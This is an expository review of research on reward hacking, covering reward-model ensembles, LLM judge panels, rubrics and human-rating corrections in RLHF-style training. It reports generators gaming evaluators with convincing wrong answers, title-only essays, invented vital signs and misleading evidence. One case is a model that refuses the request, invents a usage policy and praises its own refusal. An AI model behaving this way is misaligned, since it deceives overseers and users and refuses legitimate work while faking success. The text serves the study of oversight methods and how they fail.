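An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that when one model overrates a text, the others will not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. As in the 2022 overoptimisation experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among human raters.

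With either of the two cautious rules, the gold score did not decline in best-of-n, even with 12,500 drafts. With the plain average, it declined when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited the improvement.

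This test could not detect every shared error. The small models were trained on the gold model's labels, so if the gold model scored long answers too highly, those inflated scores would have counted as higher quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preferences and looked for specific faults in the outputs. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs ranked different drafts first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked best. In best-of-n summarisation, a larger reward model scored these ensembles' choices above the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model's choices.

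But the ensembles did not prevent faults that all their members rewarded. After models were trained for helpfulness, about half of their answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, and models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers. Penalizing disagreement between the reward models does not help here, because they agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that, far from their training data, the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

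### How much a panel adds

The same problem affects panels of language-model evaluators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of φ̄, then k judges are worth

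$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best member, so a panel may still be a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which model to trust. But unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some items were hard for people too, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

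Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a developer can't measure a panel's shared error from the panel's scores alone. If every judge gives an essay an extra point for an invented anecdote, the scores are the same as they would be if the judges were accurate and such anecdotes made essays one point better. The developer needs an outside measure of quality to distinguish the two cases. A single stronger model is an imperfect outside measure, because any random error in its scores looks exactly like an error that the whole panel shares.

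Training experiments also show the limits of panels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained on several evaluators' scores at first became more accurate at school mathematics. Its accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. In Yue and Vance's experiment, combining evaluators into a panel did not remove their shared uncertainty about the capitals of former states.

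### Self-play on school mathematics

Training can also produce wrong answers that more evaluators accept. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B both wrote and judged solutions to the GSM8K word problems. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, to make accepted answers more likely than rejected ones.

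To leave plenty of room for error, Zhou made the generator answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which held its accuracy to about 21%. On 1,319 test problems, the evaluator's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed close to 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate barely changed relative to accuracy, which rose by about three percentage points. The false progress therefore came from the evaluator's verdicts, not from DPO itself. The wrong answers that passed were neatly laid out and shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

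Zhou then gave the answers to evaluators that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each evaluator accepted before and after the first round of one run.

| Evaluator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator's own | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

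Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. It was a poor safeguard from the start, accepting 44% before training. In this run, its members were so lenient after training that they would all have accepted 47% of wrong answers even if their errors had been independent (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Correlation between their errors added only about eight points. A panel of stricter evaluators might do much better, even if their errors were just as correlated.

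Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three members accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter model outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change.

In self-play, with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and evaluator, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The rise was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

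Exploits also don't always transfer to other evaluators. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) rewarded a generator for solving mathematics problems in more varied ways, as judged by a Qwen model. Before this training, a GPT model that was not part of the reward rated the solutions as more varied than Qwen did. Afterwards Qwen gave the higher ratings, even though the generator had not broadened its approaches. The generator had learned to raise Qwen's ratings in particular, so a second evaluator would have helped detect the problem.

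### Why the gap cannot exceed one minus accuracy

Let a be the generator's accuracy, FPR the evaluator's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers it rejects. The pass rate p has two parts, the correct answers it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts:

$$p = a(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

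The inequality holds because FPR is at most 1 and FNR is at least 0, or simply because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. It implies that less accurate generators have more room to mislead an evaluator. With reasoning suppressed, Zhou's generator had a gap of 0.74, against a ceiling of 0.79. In a test where it reasoned step by step, its accuracy was 0.84, so the ceiling was 0.16, and the gap was 0.09.

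These ceilings use accuracy before training, so they hold only if accuracy doesn't fall. In Wang's mathematics experiment, accuracy collapsed with one judge and the gap reached about 0.98, above the ceiling of 0.67 calculated from the starting accuracy.

### Why a panel fails together

Zhou's explanation is that all these evaluators respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those. The other half look poor, and each judge accepts 10% of those. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers, and if the judges were fully independent, all three would accept 12.5% of them. But all three judges accept 72.9% of the convincing wrong answers, so the panel accepts 36.5% of all the wrong answers.

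If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, the panel's false-positive rate doubles to 72.9%. Requiring only a majority would not help, since that rule is more lenient. Zhou proves that no voting rule can avoid the problem if an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer and greater plausibility never makes any judge less likely to accept. The solution is to add an evaluator that responds to something other than plausibility.

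*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that average several models. A larger ensemble removes independent errors, but if its members share a bias, training converges on the outputs that the biased average scores highest.

### Answering before judging

Zhou first told the evaluator to solve each problem itself and to reject the generator's answer if it was unsure. The evaluator still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first and accept the generator's answer only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the generator's answer throughout.

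The test used only 128 problems, so the 1.2% false-positive rate means the evaluator accepted about one wrong answer. But a stricter version used all 1,319 problems and never showed the evaluator the generator's answer. The false-positive rate was almost the same, and the evaluator still accepted 97% of the correct answers. A Llama evaluator that answered first accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

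The method works because a wrong answer can pass only if the evaluator independently makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the evaluator's own error rate, which was about 7%. The false-positive rate of 71.9% under the first instruction was far higher, which shows that the generator's answer was influencing the evaluator's supposedly independent solution.

Some of the improvement may have come from having more room to do the arithmetic, rather than from answering first. The ordinary evaluator could write at most 256 tokens, and its output format put the score before the explanation. In the runs with Gemma as the generator, the evaluator that solved problems blind could write 2,048 tokens and had its reasoning mode on.

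When used as a training reward, the blind version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the generator's accuracy hardly changed. The method also requires an evaluator that can solve the problem, and such an evaluator could often have supplied the answer itself.

The method helped less in programming. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and used evaluators to choose among them. When the small model chose the best of its own programs, it was far more confident in its choice than in a single program, but the share passing hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between its verdicts and the test results grew from 0.20 to 0.59. Answering first reduced the gap for an evaluator with 8 billion parameters from 0.38 to 0.23, but raised the small model's gap to 0.64 because most of its own solutions were wrong.

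### What could take the place of an answer for an essay

Two good essays on the same topic may share almost no sentences. An evaluator that wrote its own essay first and accepted only matching ones would reject almost everything, and one that rewarded similarity would favour its own style. Zhou suggests that evaluators of open-ended text could instead settle on a rubric before reading, but does not test this.

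A rubric written in advance would stop the evaluator from adjusting its standards to suit the essay. But the evaluator would still have to judge whether the essay met each criterion, and a plausible imitation could fool it, as general sentences about leadership fooled GPT-3.5. It also matters who writes the rubric. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which trains a model to write criteria before its answer, warns that the model could choose trivial ones. To discourage this, it rewards the model for output in the required format. A separate part of the reward is based on checking the answer against a reference rubric.

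Checking facts is closer to Zhou's method. An evaluator could list the people and events in a student's original essay, then flag anything new in the revision. This check would have caught Lisa, the friend GPT-4 invented, but it would not measure whether the essay was moving or dull.

*MetaRubric* (2026) applies a related idea in training. An answer earns credit for a criterion only to the extent that it provides the required content and supports it. The training prompts come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact, so the generator can't rely on an answer that would suit both.

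### Evaluators trained on writers' edits

The strongest evidence about evaluators for creative prose comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. They trained evaluators on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs and expert writers' edits of them, assuming that the edited versions were better. They then tested the evaluators on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. Experts had judged the comparisons in four of the datasets, and members of the public had judged those in the fifth.

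The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each system agreed with the human choice. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Texts compared | Trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine text | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Longer stories by people and models | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Machine paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
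| Two human-written passages | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text, not how good the text is. Its average was still slightly higher than that of OpenAI's o3, so recognising machine text explains much of a high score. Without the first dataset, the evaluator trained on edits leads o3 by about 4 points instead of 10. That evaluator also predicted the public's preferences no better than chance, so it seems to have learned writers' taste in particular. Newer general-purpose models might do better than o3.

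Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the evaluator to select revisions, which people then judged. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, trained on the writers' edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers took part in the judging, with three of them ranking each set of three texts: the original draft, the highest-scoring revision, and a random revision from those the evaluator had scored at least as high as the original.

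The revision with the highest score had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original. The random revision is a control that separates the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of revising at all. Overall, the writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed with the evaluator only 55% of the time when two scores differed by no more than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore keep the original draft unless a revision scores much higher.

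This is direct evidence that choosing drafts with such an evaluator can improve writing for expert readers. But best-of-20 is light optimisation, and nobody trained a generator on the scores. The writers also did not judge drafts chosen by an ordinary evaluator, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from training on edits. The writers and the people who edited the training paragraphs came from creative writing programmes, so their tastes may have been unusually similar.

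A cheaper option is to keep the same model and change its rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used 52 example sections from research papers and repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, to make the rubrics favour expert writing over a model's. At first the evaluator gave the human sections an average of 3.4 and the model's 7.6. After seven rounds, the averages were 5.0 and 2.7. Instructions can therefore reverse a strong preference for machine text, but the new rubrics don't necessarily measure quality, since they might have picked up signs of machine writing, much as the AI-text detector does. A generator trained on such scores could learn to hide those signs without writing any better.

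### Reasoning, finer rubrics and length

Liu and colleagues, who trained generators on the scores of small judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b, also tested finer rubrics. They had gpt-oss-120b write rubrics for the judges that scored without reasoning, but generators trained on those judges' scores still did poorly by gpt-oss-120b's standard. Having the judges reason before scoring was more effective, especially when they reasoned for longer.

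An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to fool these judges and gpt-oss-120b by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declaring its own refusal appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On a creative writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models, although a person who had asked for a story would have seen at once that the model hadn't written one.

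Correcting for length is a much simpler change, and an obvious one to try because evaluators prefer long texts. By 2024 researchers had tried to separate length from the rest of the reward, but *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) concluded that much work remained.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests evaluators on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, with human preferences for each pair. The two texts in a pair are similar in length, and both are grammatical and factually accurate. Reward models that output only a score did badly, and language models without special training could not judge creative quality reliably. Removing the bias towards length would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved for fiction. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning were 30% more accurate than those that only scored. But these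 results are for finished texts, and Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that an evaluator that reasons can still be fooled when it is used in training.

### Evaluators that change during training

An evaluator that is accurate at the start may not stay accurate, because the generator's output changes as it learns (*EvoRS*, 2026). One remedy is to collect new preferences on the generator's latest output and retrain the evaluator. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did this for four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model instead of people to supply the preferences.

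The gap between the scores of the trained reward model and the larger one narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after the third and some overoptimisation remained. The best method was to train each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restart the generator from its original state. A generator that had already exploited an earlier reward model often failed to recover when its training continued with a new one. Improving the evaluator may therefore not be enough if the developer keeps training the same generator.

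A developer can also keep the evaluator model and update its rubric. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write argumentative essays, with a larger Qwen model as the evaluator. Every ten training batches, another model read a sample of essays and their scores, looked for loopholes and revised the rubric, 40 times in all.

They compared this with several fixed rubrics, including one written by experts in essay scoring. GPT-4o then judged pairs of finished essays. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and ratings are comparable only within a column.

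| Rubric used in training | 32B evaluator | 72B evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Updated during training | 1168 | 1244 |
| Simple starting rubric, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert rubric, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Rubric refined by GPT-4o, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

With the expert rubric and the larger evaluator, the generator often wrote only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity", and the evaluator often gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Kim and colleagues repeated the run twice and saw the same thing. With the smaller evaluator, the same rubric was the best of the fixed rubrics, so a larger evaluator does not always make training safer.

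Updating the rubric did not prevent exploits. At times the generator wrote in Chinese or produced only a title, and the next revisions of the rubric corrected this. A minimum length would have been a simpler way to stop the title-only essays, but someone would have had to think of it in advance. In another comparison, the updated rubric beat one that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. With the larger evaluator, it led by 61 points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons.

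No people rated these essays, so the results show only that GPT-4o rated them favorably. The model that revises the rubric could also share the evaluator's biases and leave a flaw in place. *EvoRubrics* (2026) tries to prevent this by rewarding its rubric writer partly for agreeing with human preferences.

Kim and colleagues' summarisation test shows why the choice of final judge matters. The model trained with the updated rubric produced summaries that shared more words with human-written ones, but GPT-4o preferred the model trained with a rubric it had helped refine. Kim and colleagues suspect GPT-4o may have favoured its own criteria.

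## Human ratings as a check on the evaluator

Many studies of stronger evaluators used another language model as the final judge, which may make the same mistakes as the evaluator. A small number of human ratings can reveal a large divergence between the evaluator's scores and human judgment, as long as people rate the generator's current output, because ratings of earlier drafts can miss it. Human raters also make mistakes that a generator can learn to exploit, so people disagree about whether human ratings are the target or only a better proxy.

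### How many ratings it takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether readers like a set of essays better after five rounds of revision. There are 23 essays, and three people rate each version out of ten, as in the essay-editing experiment. Assume different people's ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure).

The average of three ratings then has a standard error of 1.5/√3, or 0.87 points. Averaging over 23 essays reduces this to 0.18. The averages for both rounds contain this error, so the difference between them has a standard error of

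$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{3\times 23}} = 0.255$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 0.50 points. With 138 ratings in all, an observed difference of about half a point would therefore be statistically significant. If the true difference were exactly half a point, the observed difference would fall short of that about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.7 points for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

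A margin of 0.5 points is small enough to detect a large divergence. If the evaluator's average rises by 2 points and the human average by 0.1, the true human change is probably between −0.4 and 0.6, so readers do not see most of the improvement. But the ratings can't show whether the revisions helped or hurt slightly. Halving the margin would take four times as many ratings.

The calculation assumes that rating errors are independent across raters, essays and rounds, and that revision changes every essay by the same amount. If the true change varies between essays with a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin for conclusions about other essays grows to 0.65.

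Raters' tastes are a bigger problem when the same people rate every essay. Suppose instead that three people rate everything, and that their general liking for revised prose varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The margin is then 0.76. Even an unlimited number of essays would only reduce it to 0.57, so the developer would need more raters to reduce it further.

### Correcting the evaluator's average

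Human ratings can also correct the evaluator's average score on a large set of texts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the evaluator's mean on many unrated texts and subtract its mean error on a few that people have rated:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j)-Y_j\bigr)$$

Here f is the evaluator's score, Y is the human rating, N is the number of unrated texts, and n is the number of rated texts.

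For example, an evaluator gives 2,000 essays an average of 8.2. People rate another 100 essays, chosen at random from the same batch. On those, the evaluator averages 8.1 and the people 6.9, so its mean error is 1.2 and the corrected estimate is 7.0. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

where the first σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors and the second that of its scores. If these are 1.0 and 1.2, the margin is 0.20. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 100 ratings alone would give a margin of 0.29, and matching 0.20 would take about 210 of them.

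The method works even if the evaluator is badly biased, because the second term removes the average bias. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to test whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels instead of 449. In all their applications, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer. But because the method corrects only the average, it moves the scores of two drafts by the same amount and doesn't help a developer choose between them.

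An evaluator with large random errors can make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the evaluator's scores by a weight. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as one from human ratings alone.

An evaluator can reduce the number of labels needed by much less when the aim is to compare two versions of a system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested language-model evaluators on successive versions of coding agents. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the evaluator's verdicts made the interval for the difference between versions only 5% narrower. Two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so there are few differences for the evaluator to predict.

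### Why a correction from early drafts fails

In its basic form, prediction-powered inference requires the rated and unrated texts to come from the same distribution. A feedback loop breaks this condition because it changes the texts, so even a large sample of rated first drafts may not represent later drafts.

| Drafts | Evaluator's mean | Readers' mean | Evaluator's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
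| First drafts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| After five rounds | 8.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

A developer who has only the early ratings will subtract 0.2 from both evaluator averages, giving 5.8 and 8.3. The apparent gain is still 2.5 points, although readers like the essays slightly less. Subtracting the same number from both averages does not change the difference between them, so the developer could not detect the divergence with any number of early ratings.

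With evaluators that accept or reject outputs, an old correction can be worse than none. The usual correction estimates the true success rate from the acceptance rate q:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and TPR is the share of good outputs that the evaluator accepts. Suppose that 60% of an old version's outputs are good, and that the evaluator accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. It then accepts 78% in all. A new version is no better, but its failures look more convincing, so the evaluator accepts 70% of them and 82% of all outputs. The uncorrected scores show a false gain of 4 percentage points. With the old error rates, the corrected success rate for the new version is (0.82 − 0.60)/0.30, or 73%, which makes the false gain 13 points.

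Li found this problem in 20 pairs of coding-agent versions. Correcting three evaluators with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Part of the increase may be sampling noise, because the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the estimated rates. But the evaluators' error rates also really differed between agents. Across 35 agents, the evaluators accepted failed patches from stronger agents more readily, even on the same tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82.

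Software tests determined which patches had failed, so this is not direct evidence about human ratings. Li also analysed expert-labelled runs by four web agents, where the old correction raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. None of these comparisons involved training an agent against the evaluators, which could shift the error rates further.

A developer can test a correction to an evaluator's scores before reusing it on a new system. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a correction using one system's labelled outputs, then label a small sample from each new system and check whether the average remaining error is zero. The correction passed for three similar systems but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, because it overstated that system's quality. GPT-5 supplied the labels instead of people. The check tests only the average error, so a system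 could pass even if the evaluator overrated some of its outputs and underrated others.

### Which outputs people should rate

A generator may exploit outputs that are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. To find them, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, first optimise a trial model against the uncorrected evaluator and collect its outputs, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. Experts label these outputs, the developer uses the labels to correct the evaluator, and training starts again from the original model.

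In one test, a small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The evaluator rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers corrected its rubric using eight labelled notes, which they either took from the original model or selected by their own method.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
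|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after correction with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after correction with the method's notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The quality gain over the untrained model was tiny, so the main benefit was avoiding harm. Another language model, GPT-5.6, stood in for the physicians and could have missed errors that they would have noticed.

A second test used trivia questions with known answers. The user stated a wrong belief before the model answered, and the evaluator rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimising it for the evaluator's score raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the evaluator with 256 labels from the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all those answers were right and the labels therefore provided little information. Using the same number of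 labels chosen by the new method reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

High-scoring outputs are the best place to look for exploits, but they are a biased sample for estimating an average. If people rate only the top tenth of essays and the developer subtracts the error found there from the mean for all essays, the corrected mean will usually be too low. To estimate the average, people should rate a random sample of current outputs. In best-of-n, they should rate the winning drafts, since readers will see those.

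### Tail calibration in best-of-n

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested whether labels on the highest-scoring drafts can show when best-of-n will do harm. Their measure, tail excess, is the average quality of the top-scoring drafts minus the average quality of all drafts:

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_{\tau}^{1}\bigl(Q(u)-\mu\bigr)\,du$$

Q(u) is the average quality of drafts at score percentile u, μ is the average quality of all drafts, and τ is the percentile where the top-scoring group begins. If all drafts average 6.0 in quality and the top-scoring eighth averages 5.4, the tail excess is −0.6, and picking a draft from that eighth gives a worse result on average than picking at random from all drafts.

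They used 13 reward models and five kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, with 32 responses to each prompt. On half of the data, they measured the tail excess of the top four responses and, if it was negative, set a limit on the number of responses used. They then tested the limit on the other half. The tail excess was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming. In those six, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 responses. The average gain over all 65 was 0.9 points.

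This supports checking the top of the ranking, but a more ordinary measure, rank accuracy, was about as good at predicting where a limit would help. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. In simulations, though, best-of-n could still fail when rank accuracy was 83%. The study also used only 32 responses per prompt, so it could miss flaws that matter only when n is much larger.

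All the labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with human ratings of prose. A developer could try it by having three people rate the winning draft and a random draft for each of 23 prompts. That again takes 138 ratings, and the margin would be half a point or somewhat more because the drafts vary in quality. The test would show whether selection helps at the current n, but not where the turning point is.

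### Wrong answers that convince people

Human raters can be fooled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness, human approval and the training reward separately. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. They trained the first with one of two reward models that imitated human judgments. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

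Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether the model had received this training. The training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them overall and accepted more of the wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
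|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people devised. One such program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test a person tried.

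The flawed rewards seem to have caused these results. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. Carelessness doesn't explain them, since people earned more for correct judgments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

However, readers had only three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which is too long to read carefully in that time. With an hour, they might have caught many more errors. The models are also old and small, at 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

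Later work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also distinguishes approval from accuracy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two versions of an assistant on questions that contained a misconception. The more sycophantic version was more validating in 90% of comparisons but more accurate in only 23%.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four versions of an assistant. The most sycophantic version was the most likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. But when users said they liked their own work, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive about as often as the most sycophantic version's, and the rate was high for both. Checking an assistant's factual answers might therefore not reveal that it flatters people about their essays.

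### What readers believe about the author

Ratings of style also depend on who people think wrote the text. For *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version in each pair better matched a named style. Some people saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The models judged under all three conditions.

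| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the human and machine authorship labels on the same texts moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The models also changed their reasons, praising a feature when the passage was labelled as human-written and criticising it when the passage was labelled as machine-written.

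People seemed harder to sway when they could check a rule. One style banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% when they were swapped, while the share of people who chose it fell from 39% to 18%. Only about 30 people judged this pair in each condition, so the fall may be due to chance.

If raters in an essay loop know that a student wrote the first draft and a machine revised it, they may mark the revision down for that reason alone, which could create a false divergence between their scores and the evaluator's. The developer should hide the author and the revision round from both the raters and the evaluator. This may not be enough when raters can tell from the prose who wrote it, as the two experts who marked the five-sentence stories usually could.

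### Quick raters, experts and users

A quick rater, an expert and the user who asked for the text can each notice things the others miss. Quick raters give a first impression, which may be what an advertiser needs. Experts are more likely to recognise a cliché or a weak argument. Users know facts that the others can't get from the page. A student would know that Lisa, the friend GPT-4 invented, doesn't exist, and a doctor who was in the room would know that nobody took the patient's blood pressure.

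But users also have preferences that make them poor judges of quality. A student may enjoy praise for an essay more than advice that would improve it. If the essay is for a college application, the intended reader is an admissions officer, who may want something different from what the student wants.

Averaging the ratings of quick raters and experts can hide a disagreement between them. If quick raters prefer a revision by one point and experts prefer the original by one point, the average change is zero, as if nobody had noticed a difference. A developer should keep the two sets of ratings separate and decide before the test whose preferences count most. This choice matters more than adding raters, because more raters from the wrong group only give a more precise measure of that group's preferences.

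### Are human ratings the target or another proxy?

One view is that human ratings are the target by definition. This is most plausible for style, which has no definitive benchmark, as Haverals and Martin point out. If an essay's intended readers all prefer the second draft, it is hard to say what would make the first better written. On this view, the evaluator diverges when its scores rise relative to those readers' ratings, and a feedback loop that raises both has succeeded.

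The other view is that ratings stand in for something else, such as the judgment people would reach with more time and information, or a real outcome. Wen and colleagues treat human approval as a flawed measure of correctness, so they can call their result reward hacking even though approval went up.

The two views classify the same results differently.

| Evaluator's score | Quick ratings | Considered judgment or outcome | If quick ratings are the target | If they are a proxy |
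|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Divergence | Divergence |
| Rises | Rise | Flat or falling | Success | Divergence |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Rises | Divergence | Real improvement that raters missed |

Raters who would change their minds are a problem for the first view. A reader who praises the story about Lisa, learns that it is false and lowers the mark is admitting that the first mark was a mistake. Someone who holds the first view can reply that only informed ratings count. But they are then treating quick ratings as a proxy for informed ones, and so concede most of the argument wherever a text makes factual claims. They concede much less about taste, because a reader may have all the relevant facts and still like ornate prose.

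The second view is hard to apply because considered judgments are expensive to collect and outcomes are noisy. If a college admits 20% of applicants, a developer would need about 490 applicants in each group for an observed difference of five percentage points in admission rates to be statistically significant. Admission also depends on grades and the other applicants, so it is an imperfect measure of essay quality.

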